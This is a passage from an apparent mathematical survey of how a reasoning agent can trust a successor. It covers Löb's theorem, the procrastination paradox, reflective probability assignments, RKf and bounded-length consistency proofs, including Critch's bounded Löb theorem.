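Löb's theorem doesn't rule this out, because the conclusion is about κ − 1 instead of κ. We can show from outside the theory, by induction on κ, that it is sound whatever number κ stands for. If κ is 0, the new axioms are vacuously true. If all the theorems are true when κ is *n*, then the new axioms are true when κ is *n* + 1, because they require only that what the theory proves about κ be true of *n*.

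Suppose a line of agents has to keep the reservoir safe for 100 steps. At step *t*, an agent may act only if it proves "if κ > 100 − *t*, this action is safe". The condition is κ > 60 for the agent at step 40 and κ > 59 for its successor at step 41. The axioms let the agent at step 40 accept whatever its successor proves, with κ − 1 in place of κ. The successor's condition then becomes κ − 1 > 59, which is the same as κ > 60, so the agent at step 40 can approve a successor that uses exactly the same theory.

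In this version, someone has to set the number of steps at the start. The counter now appears in the sentences that the agents prove instead of in the choice of theory. This helps agents that need to share a theory, but the number of approvals they can give is still limited.

Another approach accepts the loss of strength but arranges that it never ends. Infinite descending chains of theories exist, each of which proves that the next is consistent. To build one, let ψ(*n*) be the claim that no number up to *n* codes a proof of a contradiction in ZFC, and let *U*ₙ be PA with this axiom:

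*If ψ(n), then U*ₙ₊₁ *is consistent.*

The diagonal lemma lets us define all these theories together, even though each refers to the next. If ZFC is consistent, *U*ₙ can prove ψ(*n*) by a finite check of the numbers up to *n*, so *U*ₙ proves that *U*ₙ₊₁ is consistent.

If ZFC is consistent, then all the theories are consistent and their axioms are true. To prove this, suppose first that ZFC is inconsistent, and let *m* be the smallest number that codes a contradiction in it. From *U*ₘ onwards the added axioms are vacuous, so each theory is equivalent to PA. *U*ₘ₋₁ then adds only that PA is consistent, *U*ₘ₋₂ adds that this new theory is consistent, and so on. These additions are all true, so every *U*ₙ is consistent. ZFC can carry out this argument, so it proves that if ZFC is inconsistent, every *U*ₙ is consistent. Now suppose that some *U*ₙ is inconsistent. ZFC could verify the contradiction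 and so prove its own consistency, which by Gödel's theorem would make ZFC inconsistent.

A line of agents could use this chain to look after the reservoir for ever, since that goal requires only consistent successors. But an agent using *U*₀ could not prove that the approvals will never stop, because that would amount to proving ZFC consistent. The trust between agents also depends, oddly, on a search for contradictions in ZFC, a theory that none of them uses.

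For goals that require something to happen, we could strengthen the axioms so that each theory proves the reflection schema for the next. The resulting chain is still consistent if ZFC is, but agents that use it can fail to reach their goal. Suppose one of them must press a button at some point, and each agent leaves the button alone if it can prove that a later agent will press it. The first agent reasons that the next one will either press the button or have a proof that a later one will. Because it accepts its successor's proofs, it concludes that the button will be pressed in either case, so it doesn't press it. Every later agent reasons the same way, and none of them ever presses the button.

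Fallenstein and Soares call this the procrastination paradox. Each agent has proved something false, even though its theory is consistent. A sequence of theories that ends avoids the paradox because the last agent has no successor to rely on and must press the button itself.

The mathematician Nik Weaver took a different approach in *Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness* (2013). He adds a predicate to PA for what a rational agent may *assert*. The resulting system can prove that everything it proves is assertible, a form of self-trust that PA lacks. It can't include the general law that whatever is assertible is true, since that would bring back the paradoxes. An agent using the system could prove that the claim "my successor will keep the water in" is assertible, but it couldn't always go on to prove the claim itself, so it would have to accept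 assertibility as good enough.

Fallenstein and Soares do not claim in their survey that any of these proposals solves the problem, and they concede that real agents are unlikely to rely entirely on formal proofs. They defend proofs as the best available model of how an agent can reason about a successor without predicting its actions. The usual alternative, choosing the action with the highest expected utility, doesn't model this, because calculating the utility of building a successor normally requires predicting what the successor will do in each situation.

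### Comparing a successor with the agent it replaces

In all these proposals, the agent tries to show that its successor will meet the goal. It might instead show only that the successor is no worse than the agent itself. *AI reflection problem* revives an idea of this kind that Wei Dai had posted years earlier on the SL4 mailing list. An agent that can't prove its successor's theorems true can still prove that the successor will prove exactly the same theorems as the agent. If both use *T*, the proof is trivial.

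Knowing that the successor proves what *T* proves doesn't show that its actions will be good unless *T* is reliable. The parent could adopt a rule that lets it assume *T* is consistent when judging actions, and then approve a successor that uses *T*. But to approve a successor that also uses this rule, the parent has to trust proofs in *T* plus the assumption that *T* is consistent, and that combined theory can't prove its own consistency either. So, as a participant objected, the parent can copy its theorem prover but not the rule that let it approve the copy.

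Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a design for a program that rewrites its own code once it has proved that the rewrite is worthwhile, also compares the new code with the option of keeping the old code for another turn. According to a participant in *AI reflection problem*, this comparison avoids some of the difficulty with Löb's theorem but leaves an odd asymmetry. The machine may rewrite itself as a certain program but not hand over to the same program by any other route, because only a rewrite goes through the procedure that makes the comparison. Another participant doubted whether the proof search would find even one improvement in a complicated environment.

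Demski has also recently studied when an agent would prefer to leave itself unchanged. In *Seeking collaborators* (2024), he says that a set of properties tiles if, whenever both an agent and its successor have them, no self-modification will change them. More broadly, he asks when one intelligence can trust another.

Demski, Norman Hsia and Paul Rapoport developed this approach in *Understanding Trust* (2025), where the agents choose by expected utility instead of searching for proofs. Löb's theorem therefore does not apply directly, but the result depends on what the agent assumes about its later choices. A follow-up, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, relaxes one of these assumptions by letting the agent be slightly wrong about which option its later self will find best. The error carries over to the result without growing, so if the agent's misjudgement can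 lose it at most 2 units of utility, no self-modification will look better than staying the same by more than 2 units.

This does not guarantee that the agent will keep its decision rule, because even a small apparent gain could lead it to change the rule. To prevent this, the error has to shrink towards zero as the agent learns, in every situation that a self-modification could lead to. The assumption about later choices seems to play the same role as the reflection schema does for an agent that relies on proofs. An agent can hold this assumption without contradiction, but it still has to acquire it, and the follow-up leaves open whether it can do so by learning.

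## What the theorem on self-referential probability assumes

The theorem MIRI announced in 2013 replaces the reflection schema with a claim about probabilities. An agent that can't prove "if I prove *S*, then *S*" might still have accurate probabilities about its own probabilities, and rely on them when it judges a successor. Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Bárász presented the proof in *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic*. The proof starts from any consistent theory *T*, such as ZFC or PA, whose language can code its own sentences and name the fractions.

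### Coherence and the added symbol

We add a symbol *P* to the language of *T* and read $P(\ulcorner S \urcorner)$ as "the probability of *S*". The assignment is a separate object, a function $\mathbb{P}$ that gives every sentence of the enlarged language a number from 0 to 1. The theorem is about how closely the symbol and the function can match.

The function must be *coherent*, meaning that we can obtain it by spreading a total weight of 1 over the structures that interpret the language and letting $\mathbb{P}(S)$ be the weight of those in which *S* is true. *Walkthrough of “Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic”*, a line-by-line forum post on the paper, explains that coherence is equivalent to a few rules: tautologies get 1, contradictions get 0, and $\mathbb{P}(A)$ is always the sum of $\mathbb{P}(A \wedge B)$ and $\mathbb{P}(A \wedge \neg B)$. Commenters noticed that the rules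 in the paper's draft didn't seem to guarantee that logically equivalent sentences get the same probability, so we should also require that.

To recover the weights from the rules, we build a theory at random by going through all the sentences in a list. If the sentences accepted so far settle the next one, we skip it. Otherwise we randomly accept either it or its negation, using their probabilities given what we have accepted. This produces a complete, consistent theory, which contains *S* with probability $\mathbb{P}(S)$.

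According to the theorem, there is a coherent $\mathbb{P}$ that gives probability 1 to every axiom of *T* and satisfies the following schema for every sentence *S* of the enlarged language and all fractions *a* and *b*:

$$\text{if } a < \mathbb{P}(S) < b, \text{ then } \mathbb{P}\big(a < P(\ulcorner S \urcorner) < b\big) = 1.$$

Suppose *T* is PA and $\mathbb{P}$ gives Goodstein's theorem a probability of 0.72. Then $\mathbb{P}$ gives probability 1 to the sentence "the probability of Goodstein's theorem is between 0.71 and 0.73". It also gives probability 1 to the same sentence with any narrower limits around 0.72.

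The schema has to cover sentences that contain *P*. A misprint in the first draft of *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* left them out, and a reader pointed out that the theorem would then be trivial, because every probability could be 0 or 1.

A partial converse follows. If $\mathbb{P}$ gives positive probability to the claim that $P(\ulcorner S \urcorner)$ lies between *a* and *b*, endpoints included, then $\mathbb{P}(S)$ lies in that range. If $\mathbb{P}(S)$ were above *b*, for instance, the schema would require $\mathbb{P}$ to give probability 1 to "$P(\ulcorner S \urcorner)$ is above *b*", so the claim would have probability 0.

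### The sentence "you assign this less than 30%"

Yudkowsky illustrated the theorem with the sentence "You assign this statement a probability less than 30%". The diagonal lemma supplies such a sentence *W*, with

$$T \vdash W \leftrightarrow P(\ulcorner W \urcorner) < 0.3.$$

Anyone who knew their own probabilities exactly could not give *W* a probability that fit what they knew. If they gave it 29%, they would know that *W* was true and that 29% was too low, and if they gave it 30%, they would know that *W* was false and that 30% was too high.

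The schema leads to a definite answer:

- If $\mathbb{P}(W)$ were below 0.3, $\mathbb{P}$ would give probability 1 to "$P(\ulcorner W \urcorner) < 0.3$". That sentence is equivalent to *W*, so $\mathbb{P}(W)$ would be 1.
- If $\mathbb{P}(W)$ were above 0.3, $\mathbb{P}$ would give probability 1 to "$P(\ulcorner W \urcorner) > 0.3$", so $\mathbb{P}(W)$ would be 0.
- The only value left is exactly 0.3. It causes no contradiction, because the schema applies only when $\mathbb{P}(W)$ is strictly inside an interval, and 0.3 is not strictly below 0.3.

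So $\mathbb{P}$ gives probability 1 to "the probability of *W* is between 0.2999 and 0.3001", but 0.3 to "it is below 0.3" and 0.7 to "it is 0.3 or more". One of the paper's authors was content with this limit and compared it to the way programmers avoid testing whether two floating-point numbers are exactly equal.

A similar sentence shows that some uncertainty is unavoidable. Take any sentence *A* with positive probability, and choose a rational number *p* between one third and two thirds of $\mathbb{P}(A)$. Let *B* be equivalent to "*A*, and the probability of *B* is less than *p*". By the same three cases, $\mathbb{P}(B)$ is *p*, so *B* divides the probability of *A* into two parts, each at least a third of the whole. We can divide each part again in the same way, without end, so no complete description of the world, and therefore no single structure, can have positive probability.

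### The fixed-point proof, and what it needs from *T*

The proof looks for an assignment that fits a description of itself.

1. *Collect the candidates.* The candidates are the coherent assignments that give probability 1 to every axiom of *T*. **The base theory enters here**, because there is a candidate only if *T* is consistent. A consistent theory has a model, and we can interpret *P* in that model however we like. Giving 1 to the sentences true in the model and 0 to the others is then a coherent assignment.

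2. *Check the shape of the set.* Each candidate is a point with one coordinate for every sentence. The average of two candidates is a candidate, so the set is convex. A limit of candidates is also a candidate, and all the coordinates lie between 0 and 1, so the set is compact, which here means that every sequence of candidates has a subsequence that converges to one. **The base theory enters** only through the requirement that its axioms have probability 1, which averages and limits preserve.

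3. *Describe each candidate.* For a candidate *F*, list every sentence of the form "$a < P(\ulcorner S \urcorner) < b$" for which $F(S)$ does lie between *a* and *b*.

4. *Find the candidates that accept the description.* Let $f(F)$ be the set of candidates that give probability 1 to everything on *F*'s list. To find a member, take a model of *T* and interpret *P* so that its values match those of *F*. **The base theory enters again**, because its axioms must allow this interpretation. They do, since they don't mention *P*. The set is also convex, for the same reason as in step 2.

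5. *Check that limits behave.* Suppose candidates $F_1, F_2, \ldots$ approach *F*, and candidates $G_1, G_2, \ldots$ approach *G*, with each $G_n$ in $f(F_n)$. If $F(S)$ is strictly between *a* and *b*, then so is $F_n(S)$ from some point on. Those $G_n$ give probability 1 to the corresponding sentence, so *G* does too, and *G* is in $f(F)$.

6. *Apply a fixed-point theorem.* Shizuo Kakutani's theorem, in its version for infinitely many dimensions, guarantees under these conditions that some *F* is a member of $f(F)$. This *F* gives probability 1 to every sentence on its own list, as the schema requires.

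Step 5 needs strict inequalities. If the intervals included their endpoints, $F(S)$ could be an endpoint while every $F_n(S)$ lay just outside the interval. The authors tried such intervals without success.

In step 4, $F(S)$ may be irrational, but PA's language has no irrational numbers. *Reflective probability distributions and standard models of arithmetic*, a later post about the theorem, solves this problem by treating "$a < P(\ulcorner S \urcorner) < b$" as a relation between *a*, the sentence and *b*, so no single number in the model has to be the probability of *S*.

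None of the steps uses an axiom about sets, or induction inside *T*. The argument works for Q as well as for ZFC, so Nisan could have made a stronger claim than that PA is enough. The topology in the proof does go beyond Q, but it is mathematics about the assignment, and *T* doesn't have to contain it.

The requirement that *T*'s axioms don't mention *P* limits the use of induction, because PA's induction axioms cover only formulas in PA's own language. An agent with this theory could not use induction to show that its probability for "the reservoir is safe at step *n*" stays above 99% for every *n*. The reader who noticed the restriction proposed allowing *P* in the axioms, provided that they are consistent with the list of every coherent assignment. One author agreed that this looked workable.

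Induction passes the test because it holds for every property of the ordinary whole numbers, however we interpret *P*. Other axioms fail it. Suppose we take as an axiom that, for some set *s* and every *x*, the probability that *x* is in *s* equals the probability that *x* is not in *x*. Substituting *s* for *x* forces the probability that *s* is in *s* to be one half, but most coherent assignments give it a different value.

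### Small errors with large consequences

The schema is a one-way implication. An exact version would also require that if $\mathbb{P}$ gives probability 1 to "$a < P(\ulcorner S \urcorner) < b$", then $\mathbb{P}(S)$ is strictly between *a* and *b*. No coherent assignment satisfies both directions. Let *G* be equivalent to "$P(\ulcorner G \urcorner) < 1$". In the exact version, $\mathbb{P}(G)$ is below 1 if and only if "$P(\ulcorner G \urcorner) < 1$" has probability 1. Since that sentence is equivalent to *G*, $\mathbb{P}(G)$ would be below 1 if and only if it was 1.

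With the one-way schema, $\mathbb{P}(G)$ is 1. So $\mathbb{P}$ assigns probability 1 to the sentence "the probability of *G* is less than 1", which is false of $\mathbb{P}$. Although the error is smaller than any positive fraction, an agent with these probabilities would be certain of something false about them.

The size of such errors also causes difficulties. Let *H* be equivalent to "$P(\ulcorner H \urcorner) = 0$". If $\mathbb{P}(H)$ were above 1/*n* for some ordinary positive integer *n*, $\mathbb{P}$ would assign probability 1 to "$P(\ulcorner H \urcorner) > 1/n$". That statement implies that *H* is false, so $\mathbb{P}(H)$ would be 0, a contradiction. Therefore $\mathbb{P}(H)$ is 0, and "$P(\ulcorner H \urcorner)$ is not 0" has probability 1. By the schema, "$P(\ulcorner H \urcorner) < 1/n$" also has probability 1 for every ordinary positive integer *n*. So, with probability 1, $P(\ulcorner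 H \urcorner)$ is an infinitesimal, a positive number smaller than all of these fractions.

These arguments use the diagonal lemma and the usual laws for comparing fractions. Robinson arithmetic (Q) with those laws added is strong enough for the arguments, so choosing a weaker base theory does not avoid their conclusions unless that theory lacks self-reference.

Infinitesimals exist only in structures with extra whole numbers, larger than all the ordinary ones. *Reflective probability distributions and standard models of arithmetic* proves, for theories that extend PA, that $\mathbb{P}$ must give probability 0 to the structures whose whole numbers are just 0, 1, 2 and so on. The proof relies on countable additivity, the rule that if each claim in an infinite list has probability 1, then so does the claim that they all hold. The post also constructs an alternative that gives those structures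 probability 1 and satisfies a version of the schema. This alternative is not countably additive, so each claim in an infinite list can have probability 1 even though the claim that they all hold has probability 0.

This needn't make an agent get ordinary arithmetic wrong. If *T* contained every true sentence of arithmetic, $\mathbb{P}$ would give all of them probability 1, and the extra numbers would affect only sentences about *P*. But infinitesimals can affect decisions. A participant in the 2013 thread considered an agent that can take either 5 dollars or a bet that pays 10 dollars unless a certain sentence is true. The sentence is equivalent to "my probability is below 0.1", so its probability is 0.1 and the bet is worth 9 dollars on average.

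The participant thought that a coherent assignment satisfying the schema could still lead the agent to take the 5 dollars. If the agent is certain that it won't bet, $P(\ulcorner \text{I bet} \urcorner)$ can be infinitesimal. To work out what would happen if it did bet, the agent divides one infinitesimal by another, and the schema doesn't constrain the result. The sentence could be more than 50% likely given that the agent bets, which would make the bet look worse than the 5 dollars. Another participant had found similar problems and thought that decision theory would need further ideas.

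The agent also can't believe the schema as a whole. Let *I* be a single sentence asserting that *P* is coherent, gives probability 1 to *T*'s theorems and satisfies the schema for every sentence and all fractions. We showed above that such an assignment gives *G* probability 1. The same reasoning about *P* can be formalized in *T*, so *T* proves that *I* implies $P(\ulcorner G \urcorner) = 1$, and therefore that *I* implies *G* is false. Since *G* has probability 1, *I* has probability 0, even though $\mathbb{P}$ has all the properties that *I* lists.

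*Reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence* reports this impossibility. Its author had hoped that a system could give its own reflection principle a small positive probability and then raise it by conditioning on evidence, but conditioning can't raise a probability of 0. Allowing a small fixed error for all sentences at once may not help either. A commenter recalled that Christiano had a proof against it, but the person who sketched the argument in a reply asked for somebody to check it.

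### Can an agent believe in its own soundness?

Smoofra's second reply, that an agent can believe in its own soundness "in a Bayesian sense", is correct as far as consistency goes. If PA is consistent, it is compatible with both $\mathrm{Con}(\mathrm{PA})$ and its negation. We can therefore coherently assign 99.5% probability to structures where $\mathrm{Con}(\mathrm{PA})$ is true and 0.5% to the others.

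Such a belief can be enough to approve a successor. Suppose the agent in the reservoir example accepts any action that is at least 99% likely to keep the water in, and its proposed successor acts on proofs in PA. The claim that the reservoir never overflows is of a kind that must be true if a consistent theory proves it, so the successor can cause a flood only if PA is inconsistent. The agent gives that a probability of 0.5%, so it can approve the successor without using a stronger theory.

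The agent's 99.5% confidence has to come from its starting probabilities or from evidence, because the reverse weights would be just as coherent. The example is also limited to a successor that acts on proofs. If the successor acted on probabilities, as its parent does, the parent would have to trust those probabilities as well.

The 2013 assignment gives a kind of trust in its own probabilities. For any sentence *S*, it gives a probability of at least 0.8 to the conditional "if the probability of *S* is at least 0.8, then *S*". If $\mathbb{P}(S)$ is below 0.8, the schema gives the condition probability 0, so the conditional has probability 1. If $\mathbb{P}(S)$ is 0.8 or more, the conditional is at least as probable as *S*, because *S* implies it. By contrast, Löb's theorem shows that a theory can prove "if *S* is provable, then *S*" only for sentences it already proves.

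A probabilistic version of Löb's theorem would be that if this conditional has probability 1, then so does *S*. It fails when *S* is 0 = 1, because $\mathbb{P}(0=1)$ is 0 and the conditional therefore has probability 1.

Löb's original argument fails for probabilities because internal checking loses a little precision. Suppose a system proves "if the probability of *S* is at least 80%, then *S*". An imitation of Löb's proof would use a sentence *L* equivalent to "if the probability of *L* is at least 90%, then *S*". From "the probability of *L* is at least 91%", the system can conclude that it is nearly certain that this probability is at least 90%, but not that it is nearly certain that it is at least 91%. The argument then yields "if the probability of *L* is at least 91%, then *S*", but to prove *L*, the system would need the same statement with 90%.

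We can make the gap as small as we like, but closing it would let Löb's proof go through. The example of 0 = 1 shows that every coherent assignment that satisfies the schema must violate the probabilistic Löb theorem, so the gap is not a device for blocking the proof.

*Meditations on Löb's theorem and probabilistic logic* began its search for such a theorem with "truth-teller" sentences, which assert that they are probably true. By Löb's theorem, a sentence of arithmetic equivalent to "*T* proves me" is provable. But the schema allows a sentence equivalent to "my probability is above 0.9" to have a probability of 0, 0.9 or 1, and gives no reason to prefer any of them.

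So smoofra is right about each individual sentence but wrong about the whole schema, which has probability 0. Even the result for individual sentences is less useful for successors than it looks. $\mathbb{P}$ gives near-exact values for its own probabilities, so an agent with these probabilities would already know what probability a successor with the same ones assigns to every sentence. The difficulty in the previous section was to trust conclusions that the parent can't predict. A successor that has learned or calculated more will have different probabilities, which the theorem does not cover.

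### Trusting one's later probabilities

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed a rule for this situation in 1984. If you suppose that tomorrow you will give rain a probability of 70%, you should, on that supposition, give it 70% now. The rule has exceptions. For example, someone who expects to take a drug that makes people believe they can fly shouldn't adopt that belief in advance.

*Axioms for Type-Free Subjective Probability* (Cieśliński, Horsten and Leitgeb, 2024) tests the rule in a formal system. "Type-free" means that the probability predicate applies to sentences that contain it. The paper's basic system, RKf, adds the ordinary laws of probability for finitely many alternatives to a theory of fractions that includes PA. If RKf proves a sentence, it also proves that the sentence has probability 1. Unlike the 2013 theorem, RKf allows the predicate in the induction axioms from the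 start.

RKf is inconsistent with van Fraassen's rule even when "tomorrow" is replaced by "now". Let λ be equivalent to "the probability of λ is below 1". On the supposition that λ has probability 1, the rule gives λ probability 1, but λ is false on that supposition. The supposition must therefore have probability 0. It is equivalent to the negation of λ, so λ has probability 1. Since RKf has now proved that λ has probability 1, it must also give that statement probability 1, which contradicts the probability of 0 derived above.

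In the version about the future, an agent that follows van Fraassen's rule and the laws of RKf can't be certain that its probabilities will stay the same, even if they will. Such an agent could not fully trust a successor with exactly its own probabilities.

The 2013 assignment avoids most of this trouble by using intervals. If $\mathbb{P}(S)$ is strictly between *a* and *b*, then $\mathbb{P}$ already gives probability 1 to the statement that it is, so supposing that statement changes nothing. The rule fails at the endpoints. Supposing that the probability of *W* is below 0.3 makes *W* certain, because *W* is the statement that its own probability is below 0.3.

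Gödel's theorem also limits what RKf and its extensions can prove about themselves. No consistent extension of RKf can prove "whatever this system proves has probability 1". Cieśliński and colleagues had hoped that a system might be able to prove this, since having probability 1 doesn't imply being true. But the system also proves that 0 = 1 has probability 0, so it would prove that it doesn't prove 0 = 1. That would be a proof of its own consistency, which Gödel's theorem rules out if the system is consistent.

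They leave open whether a system could prove a conditional version, in which *S* has probability 1 given that the system proves *S*, as long as "the system proves *S*" has probability above 0. The same instance, 0 = 1, seems to rule this out too. Given anything with positive probability, 0 = 1 has probability 0, so the system would have to prove that "this system proves 0 = 1" has probability 0. The quoted sentence is plain arithmetic, and in RKf such a sentence has probability 1 if true and 0 if false, so the system would again prove its own consistency.

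RKf gives arithmetic statements only these two values, so it can't represent smoofra's proposal. An agent that is 99.5% confident in PA's consistency breaks RKf's laws. This makes RKf a poor model of an agent that is unsure about mathematics. It is safe in other respects, since it proves nothing new about numbers and all its theorems are true under some interpretation in the ordinary whole numbers.

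The authors' other system, RKσ, adds countable additivity and loses this safety. It is consistent, but there is some property that it proves for 0, for 1, and for every other particular number, while also proving that some number lacks the property. The authors consider this almost as bad as a contradiction. Countable additivity also excluded the ordinary whole numbers from the 2013 assignment. Not everyone thinks a defect of this kind is fatal. A theory of truth with degrees between true and false has a similar defect, and *Infinitesimally False*, a later forum paper, argues that philosophers were too quick to abandon the theory because of it.

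Campbell-Moore's *How to Express Self-Referential Probability* drops the requirement that every sentence has one definite probability. In her semantics, some sentences have only a range, which can be as wide as 0 to 1. She also argues that principles about knowing one's own probabilities should be stated with a separate truth predicate, which makes them consistent. Her axioms capture the semantics completely only with a rule that draws a conclusion from infinitely many premises, one for each whole number, and no computer can apply that rule.

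### No program can compute the assignment

The 2013 theorem shows that a suitable $\mathbb{P}$ exists but gives no way to calculate it. No other proof could give a way, because no program can satisfy the coherence requirement alone. In fact, no program can give every theorem of Q a probability above 1/2 and every sentence that Q refutes a probability below 1/2.

Suppose a program takes any sentence and always stops with a fraction. By the diagonal lemma there is a sentence *D* such that

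$$\mathrm{Q} \vdash D \leftrightarrow \text{“the program gives } D \text{ at most } 1/2\text{”}.$$

Run the program on *D*. Q can prove the result of any particular calculation, so it proves whichever of the following is the case:

- If the program gives *D* more than 1/2, Q proves this and therefore refutes *D*. The program has given more than 1/2 to a sentence that Q refutes.
- If the program gives *D* at most 1/2, Q proves this and therefore proves *D*. The program has given at most 1/2 to a theorem.

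The program fails in both cases. Nor can any program approximate a coherent assignment over Q to within 1/4. A coherent assignment gives theorems probability 1 and refuted sentences 0, so such a program would give theorems at least 3/4 and refuted sentences at most 1/4, which is impossible by the argument above. The same holds for every consistent theory that extends Q.

This result matters more for smoofra's position than the details of the schema. Replacing ZFC with PA, EA or even Q doesn't produce a coherent assignment that a machine could use. Presburger arithmetic does have one, because a program can assign probability 1 to its true sentences and 0 to its false ones. But Presburger arithmetic has no sentences about programs or their probabilities.

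Stronger requirements put the assignment even further from being computable. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel, 2026) considers assignments that give probability 1 to every true sentence of arithmetic. By Tarski's theorem, no formula of arithmetic can define such an assignment. If only the sentences that a theory proves must get probability 1, some assignments are definable, but they are still not computable. An agent that runs on a computer therefore has to accept probabilities that are incoherent at any given moment, like those in *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016), which become coherent only in the limit.

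## What changes when a reasoner has limited time

Every real agent has a limit on the length of the proofs it can read. Gödel's theorem does not stop a theory from proving that none of its own proofs within that limit lead to a contradiction, although the proof of this gets longer as the limit rises.

### Consistency up to a given length

Let $\mathrm{Con}_T(n)$ be the bounded consistency statement that no proof of a contradiction in *T* has *n* or fewer symbols. If *T* is consistent, it can prove each of these statements by listing every string of up to *n* symbols and checking that none is such a proof. For *n* = 1,000 there are at least $2^{1000}$ strings, so nobody could write this proof down.

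In 1979 Harvey Friedman showed that the shortest proof of $\mathrm{Con}_T(n)$ in *T* has at least $n^{\varepsilon}$ symbols, for some fixed $\varepsilon > 0$, and asked whether a proof of polynomial length exists. Pudlák later showed that one does for PA, Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory and many theories with finitely many axioms, a result he reviews in *Incompleteness in the finite domain* (2016).

The short proof uses a partial definition of truth. *T* can define truth for sentences up to a given complexity, though by Tarski's theorem it cannot do so for all its sentences. A proof with *n* symbols contains no sentence longer than *n* symbols, so a definition that covers sentences up to that length is enough. *T* then proves that the axioms are true and that the rules of inference preserve truth. Every line of a proof with at most *n* symbols is therefore true, so no such proof contains the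 false sentence 0 = 1.

Friedman's lower bound comes from a sentence equivalent to "*T* has no proof of this sentence with *n* or fewer symbols". If *T* is consistent, the sentence is true and any proof of it in *T* has more than *n* symbols. *T* can derive the sentence from $\mathrm{Con}_T(n)$ in a few steps, so a proof of $\mathrm{Con}_T(n)$ can't be very short either.

Gödel's second theorem follows from Friedman's bound. If *T* proved its full consistency, it could prove each $\mathrm{Con}_T(n)$ by substituting *n*, which takes only about $\log n$ symbols to write. As *On Formally Undecidable Propositions of Nondeterministic Complexity and Related Classes* (2026) points out, these proofs would be shorter than Friedman's bound allows for large *n*.

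### What a length limit does for the reservoir

The agent in the reservoir example might want to switch on a successor that uses the same theory *T* but accepts only proofs of up to *n* symbols. For each action *b*, the agent has to prove that if *T* proves $G_b$ within *n* symbols, then $G_b$ is true. Pudlák's method for proving consistency also proves this, because it shows that the last line of every such proof is true. The agent can therefore approve the successor without using a stronger theory.

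Löb's theorem doesn't prevent this, because internal checking makes proofs longer and can take them past the limit of *n* symbols.

The parent still has to read the proof that justifies its approval. Pudlák gives sharper bounds for theories with finitely many axioms that can code sequences of their own objects, such as ACA₀, when the rules let a proof name an object after showing that one exists. Ignoring constant factors, the shortest proof of $\mathrm{Con}_T(n)$ then has between $n/(\log n)^2$ and $n$ symbols. These bounds don't settle whether it must be longer than the longest proofs it covers, but it can't be much shorter.

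This matters when a successor has more computing time than its parent, which is the usual case because most people who build a successor want it to do more than its parent. If the parent can read a billion symbols and the successor will read $10^{15}$, the lower bound is about $4 \times 10^{11}$ symbols, or 400 times what the parent can read. The constant factor could change that number, but a large enough gap between the two limits would still make the proof too long for the parent to read.

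The parent can't use one argument to cover all limits at once. PA can prove that, for every *n*, PA proves $\mathrm{Con}_{\mathrm{PA}}(n)$. If there is a contradiction within *n* symbols, PA proves everything, and if there isn't, PA can confirm this by calculation. But to conclude that every $\mathrm{Con}_{\mathrm{PA}}(n)$ is true, PA would have to infer that these statements are true from the fact that it proves them. It would then have proved its own consistency, which it can't do if it is consistent.

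### Vouching for a stronger or weaker theory

The cost also depends on how the two theories compare. As before, a "stronger" theory is one that proves the other consistent.

| The parent's theory, compared with the successor's | Length of the parent's proof that the successor's theory has no contradiction within *n* symbols |
|---|---|
| Stronger | About $\log n$ |
| The same | At least $n^{\varepsilon}$, and at most a polynomial in *n* for PA, ZFC and many others |
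| Weaker | Conjectured to grow faster than any polynomial |

The conjecture in the last row is Pudlák's. Proving it would also prove that P is not equal to NP, so nobody expects a proof soon. Pudlák supports it by considering what would follow if every theory *T* had polynomial proofs of bounded consistency for *T* plus $\mathrm{Con}(T)$. These proofs can be chained, so *T* would also have them for the far stronger theories reached by adding a consistency statement any fixed number of times.

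A parent can vouch for a successor's theory with short proofs even when that theory proves more theorems than the parent's. *Short Proofs for Slow Consistency* (2017) shows that PA has polynomial-length proofs of bounded consistency for PA plus its "slow consistency" statement, a weaker relative of $\mathrm{Con}(\mathrm{PA})$ that PA can't prove.

*The Consistency of Arithmetic* (2018) applies the conjecture to an imaginary sceptic called Ulphia. She distrusts talk of all whole numbers and asks only whether PA has a contradiction short enough for anyone to write down. If she accepts only a system weaker than PA, the conjecture implies that any proof she reads will rule out only contradictions much shorter than the proof itself. Reading it may therefore not convince her to stop looking for a contradiction in PA.

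An agent that followed smoofra's advice and reasoned in a weak theory would be in Ulphia's position whenever it had to rely on software that uses a strong one. A stronger theory is therefore useful for bounded assurances, even if physics never needs it. A parent that uses ZFC can vouch for a successor's PA proofs of up to $10^{15}$ symbols with a proof hardly longer than the one it needs for PA proofs of up to a thousand symbols.

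### Löb's theorem with a limit on proof length

Löb's theorem has a version for limited proofs. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, proved it while working at MIRI. Let $\Box_m S$ mean that *T* proves *S* in at most *m* characters, let $p(k)$ be a formula about a number *k*, and let *f* be a computable function that sets the length limit for each *k*. The theorem is:

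$$\text{if } T \vdash \forall k\,\big(\Box_{f(k)}\,p(k) \to p(k)\big), \text{ then } T \vdash \forall k > \hat{k}\;\; p(k) \text{ for some number } \hat{k}.$$

The theorem requires the limit *f*(*k*) to grow faster than $E(c \log k)$ for every constant *c*, where $E(m)$ is the length of the proof *T* needs to show that a given proof of *m* characters exists. Critch expects $E(m)$ to be roughly proportional to *m* in software designed for easy checking, in which case any limit that grows faster than $\log k$ is enough.

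The proof system must be able to represent computable functions, write the number *k* in about $\log k$ symbols, and let proofs introduce abbreviations. The argument also uses general facts about combining and checking proofs, which PA can prove. It follows Löb's original proof but keeps account of length:

1. Choose a smaller limit *g*(*k*) that grows faster than $\log k$, but slowly enough for $E(g(k))$ to stay well below *f*(*k*). The diagonal lemma gives a formula $\psi(k)$ equivalent to "if $\psi(k)$ has a proof of at most *g*(*k*) characters, then *p*(*k*)".
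2. Suppose $\psi(k)$ has such a proof. *T* can prove that it does in about $E(g(k))$ characters. Together, the two proofs yield a proof of *p*(*k*), and for large *k* its length is below *f*(*k*).
3. By the assumption of the theorem, a proof of *p*(*k*) within that limit implies *p*(*k*). *T* has now shown that if $\psi(k)$ has a proof of at most *g*(*k*) characters, then *p*(*k*). That is what $\psi(k)$ states, so *T* has proved $\psi(k)$ for all large *k* with one general proof.
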